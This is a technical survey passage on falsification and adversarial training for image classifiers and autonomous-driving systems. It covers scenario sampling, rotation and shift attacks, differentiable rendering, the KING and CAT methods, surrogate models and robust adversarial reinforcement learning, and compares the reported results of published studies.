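Developers often test a fixed list of dangerous scenarios instead of sampling traffic as it occurs. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) that passing such a list leaves the remaining risk unknown. To calculate the overall failure rate, a tester has to multiply the probability of failure in each type of scenario by how often that type occurs in traffic, then add the results.

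Zhao and colleagues also show that testing from a list of scenarios can be worse at finding faults than random testing. A fault might cause a failure in one of every 1,000 random scenarios, with all the failures in one of 100 scenario types. A thousand random tests would miss it 37% of the time (0.999^1,000). The same thousand tests could instead be divided equally, with ten for each type. If the faulty type makes up 0.2% of traffic, half of its scenarios fail, and ten tests miss the fault only 0.1% of the time. If it makes up 20% of traffic, only one in 200 of its scenarios fails, and ten tests miss the fault 95% of the time. Listing scenarios therefore makes it easier to find faults concentrated in rare situations but harder to find those spread thinly over common ones. Faults concentrated in rare situations may also matter less. In a study of large IBM systems that Zhao and colleagues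 cite, over 60% of faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a list of scenarios with a rate estimate. To estimate the rate, the simulator runs normal traffic until another vehicle could plausibly cause a crash, then makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely. The weight of a run is the product of p/q over its steps. Steps with normal behaviour contribute a factor of 1, which helps keep the weights from becoming extreme on long drives.

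The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports that the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe passed 6 of 14 scenario tests and crashed about 3 times per 1,000 simulated miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in Michigan. In the tests, the software also stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts, a fault that its developers then fixed.

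A system this unsafe hardly needs importance sampling. Plain simulation would estimate its crash rate with a relative standard error of 10% after about 33,000 miles, compared with about 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. The estimate for the safer car would depend much more on how realistic the simulated traffic is. As evidence of realism, Liu and colleagues report that simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. But the method tunes the frequency of human errors until the simulated crashes match real statistics, which partly explains the agreement. The agreement also doesn't show that simulated drivers would react realistically to an automated car, which may brake or hesitate where a person would not.

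## Rotated and shifted images: the search inside adversarial training

The search inside adversarial training runs again at every training step, unlike the searches described so far. In most research on adversarial training, the search can change every pixel of an image slightly. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let it choose only three numbers: a rotation of up to 30°, and a horizontal and a vertical shift of up to about 10% of the image's size. Each search is then much like a small falsification problem, with an image classifier as the system under test and a wrong label as the failure.

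The team used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They shifted images by at most 3 pixels in the first two and 24 in ImageNet.

Let δ stand for the three numbers, Δ for the allowed combinations and T(x, δ) for the transformed image. The inner solver looks for the

maximum over δ in Δ of L(w, T(x, δ), y),

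where w, y and L again stand for the weights, the correct label and the loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that ordinary pixel attacks are the special case T(x, δ) = x + δ. The training loop is therefore the same for both, and only the search differs.

### One training step

Engstrom's team trained networks with a solver that tries ten random transformations of each image. One step works as follows:

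1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. For each image, draw ten random combinations of angle and shifts, and run the network on the ten transformed versions.
3. Keep the version with the highest loss and discard the other nine.
4. Compute how the average loss on the kept versions changes with each weight, treating the transformations as fixed.
5. Move the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers this loss, and go on to the next batch.

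For each image, ordinary training needs one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. This loop needs ten forward passes and one backward pass, so training takes roughly six times as long. The search accounts for all the extra time. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) notes the same for solvers that follow gradients.

### Why the gradient at the worst case is the right one

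The fourth step needs a justification, because the worst transformation depends on the weights. Write φ(w) for the highest loss over Δ and δ* for the transformation that produces it. By the chain rule, the slope of φ has two parts:

dφ/dw = ∂L/∂w + (∂L/∂δ)(dδ*/dw).

Training computes only the first part. At a maximum inside Δ, ∂L/∂δ is zero, so the second part vanishes. On the edge of Δ, a small change in the weights either leaves δ* in place or moves it along the edge, where the loss is flat, so the second part is again zero. More generally, *Danskin's theorem* (1967) states that if there is a single worst δ, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at that δ.

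In a made-up example, the loss is L = wδ − δ²/2. The worst δ equals w, so the worst-case loss is φ = w²/2, and its slope at w = 1 is 1. Fixing δ at 1 and differentiating L with respect to w also gives 1.

If the search stops at δ = 0.6, training uses a loss of 0.42 instead of 0.5 and a slope of 0.6 instead of 1. The step still decreases w, but by too little. If the search stops at δ = −0.2, the slope is −0.2, so training increases w, which raises the true worst-case loss.

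The theorem requires Δ to be closed and bounded, and the loss to have a gradient in the weights w that varies continuously with both w and δ. It doesn't require a gradient in δ, so black-box search can serve as the inner solver, provided it finds the maximum.

Real networks don't quite meet these conditions. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* acknowledges that common network components put kinks in the loss, which should rarely matter, and that its solver finds only local maxima. On the second problem, it argues that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the step makes progress against an attacker confined to that region, which is a much weaker assurance. The stronger evidence comes from its experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation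 Models* (2019) also concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply and relies on the method's practical success.

When two transformations, A and B, tie for the highest loss, training on only one of them can also make the worst case worse. Suppose A's loss rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight, while B's loss falls by 2 for each unit of the first weight and rises by 1 for each unit of the second. Training on A alone might lower the first weight by 0.1, which reduces A's loss by 0.1 but raises B's by 0.2. Lowering the second weight by 0.3 as well would have reduced both losses by 0.1.

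*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* states that a step based on any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. Its proof shows that the loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, and the paper concludes that the loss falls when they move the opposite way. This conclusion fails in the example, where the loss rises in both directions. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Latorre and colleagues traced this flaw to the use of a single adversarial example and proposed combining the gradients from several. Exact ties are probably rare, but near-ties can have the same effect when the steps are large enough.

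### Three inner solvers compared

*Projected gradient ascent* starts from a random δ and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the loss. If a step leaves Δ, the method returns to the nearest point in Δ, for example by reducing an angle of 31° to 30°. Engstrom and colleagues ran it for 200 steps and compared it with the worst of ten random draws and with a full grid of 5 × 5 shifts and 31 angles. The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks under each attack.

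| Attack | Passes through the network per image | MNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 1 | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 400 (half of them backward) | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random draws | 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random transformation. Ten random draws lowered it far more, with a fortieth of the computation used by the gradient steps. They still missed many failures, because images differ greatly in how many transformations fool the network. CIFAR10 accuracy was 60.9% after one random draw, so if every image were equally vulnerable, ten draws would leave an accuracy of 0.609^10, or 0.7%, instead of 20.1%.

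Even the grid gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. Its ImageNet shifts are 12 pixels apart, and much smaller shifts can change a network's prediction. In *Lost in Translation* (2024), the large vision model DINOv2 scored below 63% when an adversary chose one-pixel shifts.

### Why gradient ascent fails here

Gradient ascent works well on pixel changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses, so it hardly mattered which one a run reached.

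With rotations and shifts, the maxima of the loss differ widely in height. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks and, on MNIST, large flat areas where the gradient is little help in finding a peak. The angles that fool a network often lie in several separate ranges. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that having so few parameters makes the problem worse. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a pixel attack that can't increase the loss in one direction can usually do so in another, while a search over one angle and two shifts has few other directions to try.

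How well gradient ascent works also depends on the network. On a CIFAR10 network trained against pixel attacks, gradient ascent over rotations and shifts cut accuracy to 33%, compared with 58% for one random transformation. This may be because such training smooths the loss surface. Choosing the worst of ten random transformations was still more effective, cutting accuracy to 19%.

Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, found the same weakness in an experimental landing system at Airbus. A network locates the runway's corners in a camera image, and a geometric solver computes the aircraft's position from them. The search varies the camera's roll angle and the image contrast, and an error above 1,000 metres counts as a failure. With roll limited to 10° and two seconds per image, gradient ascent levelled off at a median error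 of about 500 metres, while a global search passed 1,000. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because a missed runway counts as a fixed error of 5,000 metres, and the gradient is zero where the error is constant.

The global search was GeoRobust, introduced in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023). It divides Δ into boxes, tests the centre of each, and keeps splitting the boxes that could still contain the worst case, assuming the loss doesn't change too abruptly. With rotation, shifts and scaling combined, it reduced an ImageNet network's accuracy to 46%, as did a grid search, while random draws reduced it to 49%. However, the number of rounds needed for a given precision can grow exponentially with the number of transformation parameters.

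### What training on the worst of ten achieved

The next table compares four ways of training. "Grid" is the accuracy against the full grid of rotations and shifts.

| Training | CIFAR10, original images | CIFAR10, grid | ImageNet, original images | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| Against pixel attacks | 80.2% | 6.0% | – | – |
| One random transformation per image | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
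| Worst of ten per image | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR10, random transformations account for most of the improvement, much as varied new images did for the taxiing aircraft. Choosing the worst of ten added another ten points but took about six times the computation. The 20-point gain on ImageNet is harder to interpret, because training on random transformations lowered accuracy on original images by ten points, while training on harder ones did not lower it. The network in the third row may have trained poorly for some other reason.

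Training against pixel attacks helped little on CIFAR10, and on MNIST it reduced accuracy against the grid from 26% to 1%. In tests by Wang and colleagues, an adversarially trained ImageNet network had 30.6% accuracy under geometric attack, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary version. Adversarial training thus gives little protection against changes outside the set Δ that it searched.

### A cheap solver for training, a strong one for evaluation

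Ten draws can be enough for training because the loop returns to each image many times. Over 100 passes through the data, it tries 1,000 transformations of every image, more than the grid does. It may find a failure in one pass that it missed in the previous one, and a correction learned on one image may help with others. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* uses the same reasoning to justify starting gradient ascent only once per image at each training step.

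An evaluation counts an image as a success when the search finds no failure, so a weak search can only overstate robustness. With gradient ascent as the search, the standard CIFAR10 network appears to withstand rotations and shifts on 62.7% of images, but the true figure is at most 2.8%.

A solver that takes little compute can also ruin training if the network learns to exploit patterns in the solver's output. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* trained a CIFAR10 network against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. The network's accuracy was 95.1% against that attack, higher than its 90.3% on unaltered images, but 0.0% against an attack that takes seven smaller steps. The one-step attack produces such a narrow range of changes that the network learned to handle only those. Training against the seven-step attack gave 50.0% accuracy against the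 same attack and 45.8% against a 20-step one, a much smaller drop. Random draws are less open to this kind of exploitation because they don't follow the network's gradient.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which trains against an adversary for a different purpose, uses different searches for training and evaluation. In training, it keeps one set of adversarial values throughout and updates it three times per batch. Those values might get stuck in a poor local optimum, so the evaluation starts with new values on every batch and takes more steps.

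### Training over 13 to 69 parameters

*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) extended the approach from altered photographs to whole synthetic scenes. Its programs turn a list of parameters, such as lighting, layout and body pose, into an image with its correct answer. The networks estimate which way a surface faces, mark the pixels that belong to a chair, or locate the joints of a human figure.

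The training method, Simple-PAT, runs 16 small CMA-ES searches alongside training. Each batch contains 14 scenes from each search and 32 uniformly random ones. The network's errors on these scenes guide the searches, and the same scenes then train the network. Because the network keeps changing, each search combines results from two steps before it moves. Every 40 steps, the method restarts the quarter of the searches that find the lowest errors or lie too close to others.

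To evaluate the networks, Nugent and Deng ran six search methods on each one, with a million scenes per method. They then tested every network on the worst scenes found for all the other networks. The table shows the worst error, averaged over five training runs. The error for chairs is the log loss per pixel, which is 0.69 for pure guessing.

| Task | Parameters | Uniform random training | Worst 13 of 256 random scenes | Simple-PAT |
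|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface direction | 25 | 43.4° | 38.4° | 27° |
| Chairs, simple scenes | 13 | 4.78 | 3.72 | 2.16 |
| Chairs, full scenes | 69 | 2.50 | 2.49 | 0.87 |
| Body joints | 49 | 742 mm | 691 mm | 389 mm |

On average, Simple-PAT's worst error was 2.11 times lower than uniform training's, but its median error was higher, for example 27 millimetres instead of 16 for body joints. Training on the worst 13 of 256 random scenes, the closest equivalent to the worst of ten, helped much less. Picking the worst of a few random draws therefore seems to work for three parameters but not for dozens, where bad scenes take up too little of the space.

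The choice of search also changed which network looked best. These are the worst errors on simple chair scenes, before the exchange of scenes between networks:

| Search | Uniform random training | Worst 13 of 256 | Simple-PAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 0.567 | 0.023 | 0.383 |
| CMA-ES | 4.52 | 3.58 | 0.072 |
| TuRBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation | 4.44 | 3.42 | 1.71 |
| Highest of all six searches | 4.71 | 3.62 | 1.77 |

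When tested on a million random scenes, the network trained on the worst 13 of 256 looks far more robust than Simple-PAT's, but the highest error that the six searches found in it is about twice as high as in Simple-PAT's. CMA-ES is also misleading, because it finds almost nothing wrong with the network trained against it, although it does as well as TuRBO on the uniformly trained one. The evaluation used a much stronger version of CMA-ES than training did, so a larger budget for the same kind of search wasn't enough to expose that network's errors. The box-splitting method behind GeoRobust did badly with this many parameters. On surface directions, it found a worst error of only 3.1° in the uniformly trained network, compared with 43.4° for CMA-ES.

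Simple-PAT is also unstable. In a repeat of the surface-direction experiment with 15 training runs, two networks still had worst errors above 40°. On the scenes that caused those errors, networks from other runs were off by 15.7° on average, so one run can produce a network that fails on scenes that networks from other runs handle better. All the tests used scenes from the same programs as the training scenes, and Nugent and Deng leave open how well the robustness carries over to real images.

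The method depends on very fast image generation. The programs produce 320 to 8,700 scenes per second on one graphics card, and each network trained on 5.12 million scenes. The ScenicRules driving tests take 20 seconds per run, so 5.12 million runs would take more than three years on one machine.

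## Differentiable renderers and surrogate models: gradient attacks on scenario parameters

The gradient of ρ gives its slope in every scenario parameter at once, but the physics and graphics code in most simulators doesn't compute it. A tester can estimate the slopes by changing one parameter at a time and simulating again. With 1,280 parameters, estimating one gradient this way takes 1,281 simulations.

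*Automatic differentiation* requires far less computation. It applies the chain rule to every operation in a program, working backwards from the result. *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) used it in a simulator of five drones flying through wind, with 1,280 numbers describing the wind. A run took about 0.033 seconds without the gradient and 0.054 seconds with it. However, every step from θ to ρ must be differentiable or have a differentiable replacement.

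### Gradients through the renderer

A renderer R turns scene parameters θ into an image x = R(θ). If L is the loss of a network that receives this image, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂x)(∂x/∂θ).

The first factor is the gradient that ordinary pixel attacks use. The second is the rate at which each pixel changes as an object turns or the light shifts. In an invented image with two pixels, turning a car by one degree darkens the first pixel by 3 units and brightens the second by 2. If the loss rises by 0.1 per unit of brightness in the first pixel and 0.4 in the second, turning the car raises the loss by 0.1 × (−3) + 0.4 × 2, or 0.5 per degree.

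Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, used this rule to turn three pixel attacks into attacks on scene parameters. The semantic version of the fast gradient sign method repeats the step

θ ← θ + α sign(∂L/∂θ),

with a different step size α for each kind of parameter, because steps that are too large produce unrealistic images. Semantic gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its slope and returns to the allowed range if it leaves it. The semantic Carlini–Wagner attack also penalises large changes. Each attack took five steps.

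The main target was the image classifier VGG-16, which had to recognise rendered objects from 12 classes, such as cars, buses and boats. The attacks changed the camera angle (the pose) and the points that define the object's surface (the shape). For comparison, the team drew five poses per image, either at random or from a Halton sequence, and checked whether any of them fooled the network. The wider of the two sampling ranges was 0.75 radians (43°) in each direction.

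| Method | Accuracy, pose only | Accuracy, pose and shape |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Semantic Carlini–Wagner | 54.3% | 48.5% |
| Semantic fast gradient sign | 61.5% | 52.9% |
| Semantic gradient descent | 74.1% | 65.7% |
| Five random poses, wide range | 58.2% | – |
| Five Halton poses, wide range | 27.4% | – |

Jain and colleagues' gradient attacks take five steps per image, each with a backward pass as well as a rendering, yet the paper calls sampling inefficient because it needs five tries per image. The fast gradient sign attack could change each pose parameter by at most 0.75 radians (five steps of 0.15), the same range as the samples. When only pose was varied, it did slightly worse than random sampling and far worse than Halton sampling. Halton sampling also did the most damage to a second classifier, ResNet-50. Engstrom and colleagues likewise found, for rotated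 photographs, that gradient ascent was a poor way to search a few parameters.

The team then replaced half of the training images with counterexamples and retrained the networks. VGG-16 scored between 80% and 92% against new attacks computed on the retrained versions, compared with 48% to 69% before retraining. ResNet-50 gained much less. Its three retrained versions scored 33%, 57% and 59% under new semantic gradient descent attacks, while the original had scored 61% on a larger test set. The team didn't retrain a network on randomly turned objects, so the improvement in VGG-16 may come from more varied poses rather than from the gradients.

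An object detector was harder to fool. Changing a single feature of a scene, such as colour or position, left its average precision at 98% or above. Changing the position, rotation and shape of the cars together lowered it from 99.4% to 65.9%. Retraining raised average precision on these altered scenes to 72.8%, but precision on ordinary images fell to 84.7%.

Gradients are more useful when a scene has many parameters. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) describes light with 147 coefficients and shape with the positions of more than 10,000 surface points. Its renderer assumes matte surfaces, distant lights and light that bounces only once, so the derivatives can be written as formulas. Changes that followed the gradient fooled a classifier more often than random changes within the same limits.

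The team also tested retrained networks on 500 real photographs of oranges under projected light. Networks trained on an ordinary image collection recognised 4.6% of them. Adding 100 rendered images with random lighting raised this to 40.4%, and using adversarial lighting instead raised it to 65.8%. Random lighting therefore accounts for more than half of the gain, and the adversarial search accounts for the rest. The test covers only one kind of object in a laboratory.

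### KING: gradients through the motion of other cars

Many driving failures depend on how other cars move, and simple differentiable equations can describe that motion. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) uses the *bicycle model*, which treats a car as one front wheel and one rear wheel. The model calculates the car's next position, heading and speed from their current values, the steering and the acceleration.

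KING searches for the steering and acceleration of up to four other cars at each of 80 time steps, which makes up to 640 numbers. It works as follows:

1. Start with ordinary traffic and simulate 20 seconds in closed loop.
2. Stop if the car under test has collided with another car.
3. Otherwise, compute a cost that falls as the nearest other car gets closer on average. Add penalties for other cars that leave the road or come too close to each other.
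4. Calculate how the cost depends on each steering and acceleration value, adjust those values to lower it, and simulate again.

A change in another car's steering affects KING's objective directly, by moving that car, and may also affect it indirectly, by making the car under test brake or swerve. KING's gradient includes only the direct effect. Including the indirect effect would require differentiating through the renderer and the driving network, which takes longer and is impossible if either is not differentiable. KING still simulates how the car under test reacts after every adjustment, so the collisions it finds are real closed-loop failures.

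The next table compares the searches on 240 scenarios, with up to 180 seconds on one GPU for each scenario. The system under test was a driving network that receives an overhead map of the road and the other vehicles.

| Search | Scenarios with a collision | Average time to reach 50% (s) | Time per iteration (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 66.7% | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 65.0% | 14.3 | 1.7 |
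| CMA-ES | 68.3% | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| Gradient with both effects | 75.8% | 16.1 | 3.3 |
| KING | 82.5% | 7.8 | 1.9 |

CMA-ES did not beat random search by more than chance could explain. KING found collisions in 14 percentage points more of the scenarios than CMA-ES, though it had time for only about 95 iterations, compared with 129 for CMA-ES. But KING was hardly faster at finding collisions in the first half of the scenarios, so gradients helped mainly with the harder ones. The complete gradient did worse than KING's partial one, probably because there was time for only 55 iterations. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the effect that the partial gradient leaves out matters more for a driving network that resists attacks better.

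KING also works when the renderer provides no gradient. It caused collisions in about 80% of scenarios for TransFuser, which drives in CARLA using a camera and laser scanner. For both networks, a rule-based driver with perfect information could not avoid a collision in around 20% of the scenarios, so the collision rates overstate the number of correctable faults.

Hanselmann and colleagues then trained the first network further and tested it on held-out KING scenarios. More training on ordinary traffic alone cut the collision rate from 100% to 57%, and adding KING scenarios to the training cut it to 29%. Ordinary training helped because the other cars repeated fixed movements, so a small change in driving style could avoid a collision. A new search against the retrained network would have been a harder test. On hand-made intersection scenarios, the collision rate fell from 17.5% to 8.1% after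 training that included KING scenarios and rose to 19.5% after training on ordinary traffic alone.

KING's penalties don't make the other cars drive like people. STRIVE, a method from the same period, searches the internal variables of a model trained on recorded traffic, so the movements resemble that traffic. Newer tools use diffusion models for the same purpose. *LD-Scene* (2025) uses a language model to help guide one and keeps the trajectory that best meets the guidance objective. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) steers a single adversarial car in closed loop against a planner it treats as a black box, so it needs no gradient through the planner. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a recurring conflict in which pure attacks produce odd behaviour and strict realism can make attacks less effective.

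### NNFal: attacking a network that imitates the system

If nothing in the simulator is differentiable, a neural network can learn to imitate it. Kundu and colleagues do this in NNFal, the neural-network half of FlexiFal. Their network takes the starting state, the control points and a time, and predicts the system's state at that time. They then attack the network with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard pixel attack, or with verification tools that analyse whole ranges of inputs.

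An existing tool, DNNF, translates the search for an unsafe state, such as a speed above 120, into an equivalent set of problems that pixel attacks can solve. The translation works only when the requirement is to avoid an unsafe region, so NNFal can't handle the transmission's gear requirements.

An input that fails on the surrogate may be safe on the real system. PGD is good at finding inputs on which a network errs, so it can easily find the surrogate's mistakes. NNFal therefore runs each candidate on the real simulator. If the run is safe, it excludes that input and searches again, up to a limit of one hour. It doesn't retrain the network on false alarms, so the same error can produce another false alarm nearby. Successful attempts needed up to nine exclusions. Running candidates on the simulator can't reveal failures on inputs that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be safe.

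NNFal found violations of 14 of 37 requirements, while the decision tree found violations of 33. NNFal doesn't support 13 of the 37, so it succeeded on 14 of the 24 it could attempt. On the transmission's AT1 requirement, NNFal succeeded in one trial of ten with either kind of attack, while the decision tree failed within the time limit. NNFal ran out of memory on AT2, a limit on engine speed for which random sampling finds a violation after about 19 simulations.

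In the successful AT1 trial with PGD, the attack took 0.1 seconds and the checks on the real simulator took 72 seconds. Creating the training data had taken 21 minutes of simulation, and training the network had taken four hours. At about 0.3 seconds per run, the data alone would use about 4,000 simulations, well over the competition's limit. The surrogate can be reused for other requirements on the same system, which spreads the setup time across them, but a change to the system would require new data and training.

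### A surrogate for part of a driving network

A surrogate can be more accurate if it replaces only the part that blocks the gradient. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) attacked SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two networks that plan a car's path from camera images. Rendering one realistic scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics card, and they estimate that searching with the real planner would take about 60 renderings per scene, or 4,300 hours for 50 scenes.

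In about 96% of each planner's collisions on a closed-loop benchmark, the planner had detected the other vehicle before hitting it. The team therefore kept the path-planning part of each network and replaced the image-processing part with a small new network, which converts the true positions of vehicles and lanes into the internal numbers that the planning part expects. Gradients can then pass through the planning part and a bicycle model to the other car's steering and acceleration. These gradients include the planner's reaction, which KING leaves out. Searching for 50 scenes took 30 hours, and rendering them took another 70.

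On 5,119 real driving samples, 60% to 67% of the collisions the surrogates predicted also occurred with the real planners. The surrogates missed 43% of SparseDrive's collisions and 46% of DiffusionDrive's. When the team rendered the finished attacks, SparseDrive collided in 32 of the 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26, so many of the attacks were false alarms. The team still used the false alarms for training because each scene came with a safe path for the planner to learn.

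Training each model on the scenes built to attack it cut SparseDrive's collision rate on the benchmark from 28.0% to 12.2% and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%. DiffusionDrive's rate fell only to 30.8% when it trained on attacks against SparseDrive, which suggests that its surrogate captured weaknesses specific to DiffusionDrive. SparseDrive did almost as well when trained on attacks against DiffusionDrive, with a rate of 15.7%. However, the team did not try a gradient-free search on the surrogate, which runs so fast that random sampling or CMA-ES might have found equally useful scenes.

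### When gradients mislead

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so it can miss failures that depend on a sudden one. For example, while a van completely hides a pedestrian, moving the pedestrian ten centimetres changes no pixels and the gradient is zero, even though moving them a little further would bring them into view and make the car brake. Contact between solid objects causes a similar problem, because a tiny shift can turn a miss into a hit and abruptly change how both objects move. Dawson and colleagues reduce the problem in their renderer by blurring the scene and rounding its edges, but the search then runs on a slightly different scene.

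Discrete choices, such as the transmission's choice of gear, also block gradients, because the slope is zero until the choice changes. DiffusionDrive scores several possible paths and follows the best. Seyam and colleagues had to soften this choice to let gradients through, so the softened planner is no longer exactly the system under test.

Long runs make the gradient less useful even when every step is smooth, because the gradient multiplies the effects of all the steps. If each of 80 steps enlarges a small change by 10%, the change grows about 2,000-fold by the end, and the gradient is accurate only for minute changes. If each step shrinks the change by 10%, only about 0.02% of it remains, so early steering and braking have almost no effect on the gradient.

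Because the robustness value keeps only one minimum or maximum, its gradient reflects a single moment of a single clause. KING avoids this by averaging the distance over the whole run, so every moment contributes. But a car that drives safely alongside for 20 seconds has a small average distance, while one that crosses the road at speed and causes a crash may have a large one. KING therefore uses the average only to guide the search and checks for collisions separately.

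Dawson and colleagues measured how much these problems matter for repairing control systems. On tasks without cameras, gradient-based methods produced systems with lower failure rates than gradient-free methods did. On tasks with cameras, ordinary gradient descent lost this advantage, possibly because objects that hide one another make the gradients erratic. RADIUM handles these tasks better because it adds random noise to each gradient step, simulates the result, and usually rejects the step if the outcome is much worse than the gradient predicted. A misleading gradient then wastes a simulation but is less likely to move the search far in the wrong direction.

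## Driving policies trained on the failures a search finds

In the TaxiNet and KING experiments, researchers retrained a system on failures they had already found. A falsifier can instead run throughout training and always attack the current driving policy, as the inner solver does in adversarial training.

### One round of closed-loop adversarial training

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, built such a loop from 500 real traffic scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which they replayed in the MetaDrive simulator. Each scene lasts nine seconds. CAT keeps the first second as recorded and rewrites the movements of one other vehicle for the remaining eight. One round works as follows:

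1. Pick a recorded scene at random.
2. Give its first second to DenseTNT, a network that predicts how traffic will move. DenseTNT proposes 32 trajectories for the other vehicle, each with a probability.
3. Look up the trajectories that the driving policy took in its last five attempts at this scene, and how probable each was.
4. Check whether each proposed trajectory overlaps with each of the five. An overlap at time step k scores 0.99^k, so later collisions, which are harder to predict, count for slightly less. No overlap scores zero.
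5. For each proposed trajectory, average the scores over the five attempts, weighted by their probabilities, and multiply by the trajectory's own probability. Choose the trajectory with the highest result.
6. Run the current policy against the chosen trajectory, update the policy by reinforcement learning, and store the path it took for the next attack on this scene.

In an invented example, the five attempts are equally likely and every collision happens at step 30, which scores 0.74. An ordinary lane change with probability 0.1 collides with one of the five attempts, giving 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.74, or 0.015. A sharper cut-in with probability 0.04 collides with four and gets 0.024. A wild swerve with probability 0.001 collides with all five but gets 0.0007. CAT selects the cut-in because it is plausible and likely to cause a crash.

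CAT resembles training on the worst of ten random rotations, but it compares its candidates with old runs instead of testing them on the current policy. This saves a lot of time, since CAT needed 3.3 seconds per scene and STRIVE needed 153. At those rates, 10,000 attacks would take about nine hours with CAT and almost 18 days with STRIVE. But the current policy may react differently than it did in the old runs and avoid the crash. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, CAT's attacks made a trained policy crash in 69% of scenes. Another team later measured 30% against a different policy.

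### What CAT achieved

The team trained policies on 400 scenes and tested them on the other 100, first with the recorded traffic and then with new CAT attacks generated against each trained policy. Completion is the share of the route that the car covers.

| Training traffic | Completion, recorded traffic | Crashes, recorded traffic | Completion, CAT attacks | Crashes, CAT attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
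| Recorded only | 72.9% | 19.9% | 63.5% | 43.3% |
| Rule-based attacks | 62.4% | 15.6% | 56.7% | 30.3% |
| Attacks generated once, before training | 68.9% | 17.2% | 63.5% | 37.0% |
| CAT | 72.5% | 13.4% | 67.6% | 28.2% |

Attacks generated once lowered the crash rate under attack by 6 percentage points, and attacks that kept up with the policy lowered it by another 9. That is good evidence for running the search inside the loop. (The two completion figures of 63.5% also have identical standard deviations, so one may be a copying error.)

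Training on rule-based attacks protected against CAT's attacks almost as well as training on CAT itself, but the resulting policy covered much less of the route. Driving less can itself reduce crashes, so it helps to divide crashes by distance covered. In recorded traffic, this gives about 0.27 crashes per full route for the policy trained without attacks, 0.25 for the one trained on rule-based attacks and 0.19 for the one trained on CAT. By this rough measure, rule-based training made ordinary driving only slightly safer.

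The test attacks came from the same search that CAT used in training, so the last column doesn't show whether the policy would withstand attacks found by a different search. The improvement in recorded traffic doesn't have this problem, because no search produced that traffic.

### An adversary that learns

CAT's attacker has no strategy of its own and picks from a list each time. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, made the attacker a second neural network that learns alongside the first. The main network, the *protagonist*, controls a simulated robot and receives a reward r at each step. The *adversary* pushes on the robot and receives −r. If R is the protagonist's expected total reward, the two networks together address the problem

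maximise over the protagonist's weights: the minimum over the adversary's weights of R.

This is the adversarial training problem with the sign changed. The algorithm alternates between training the protagonist against a fixed adversary and training the adversary against a fixed protagonist. The adversary doesn't start its search from scratch each time, because its weights retain what it has learned. It can also respond to the robot at every step. In one task, a cart had to balance a pole. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up to keep it from falling.

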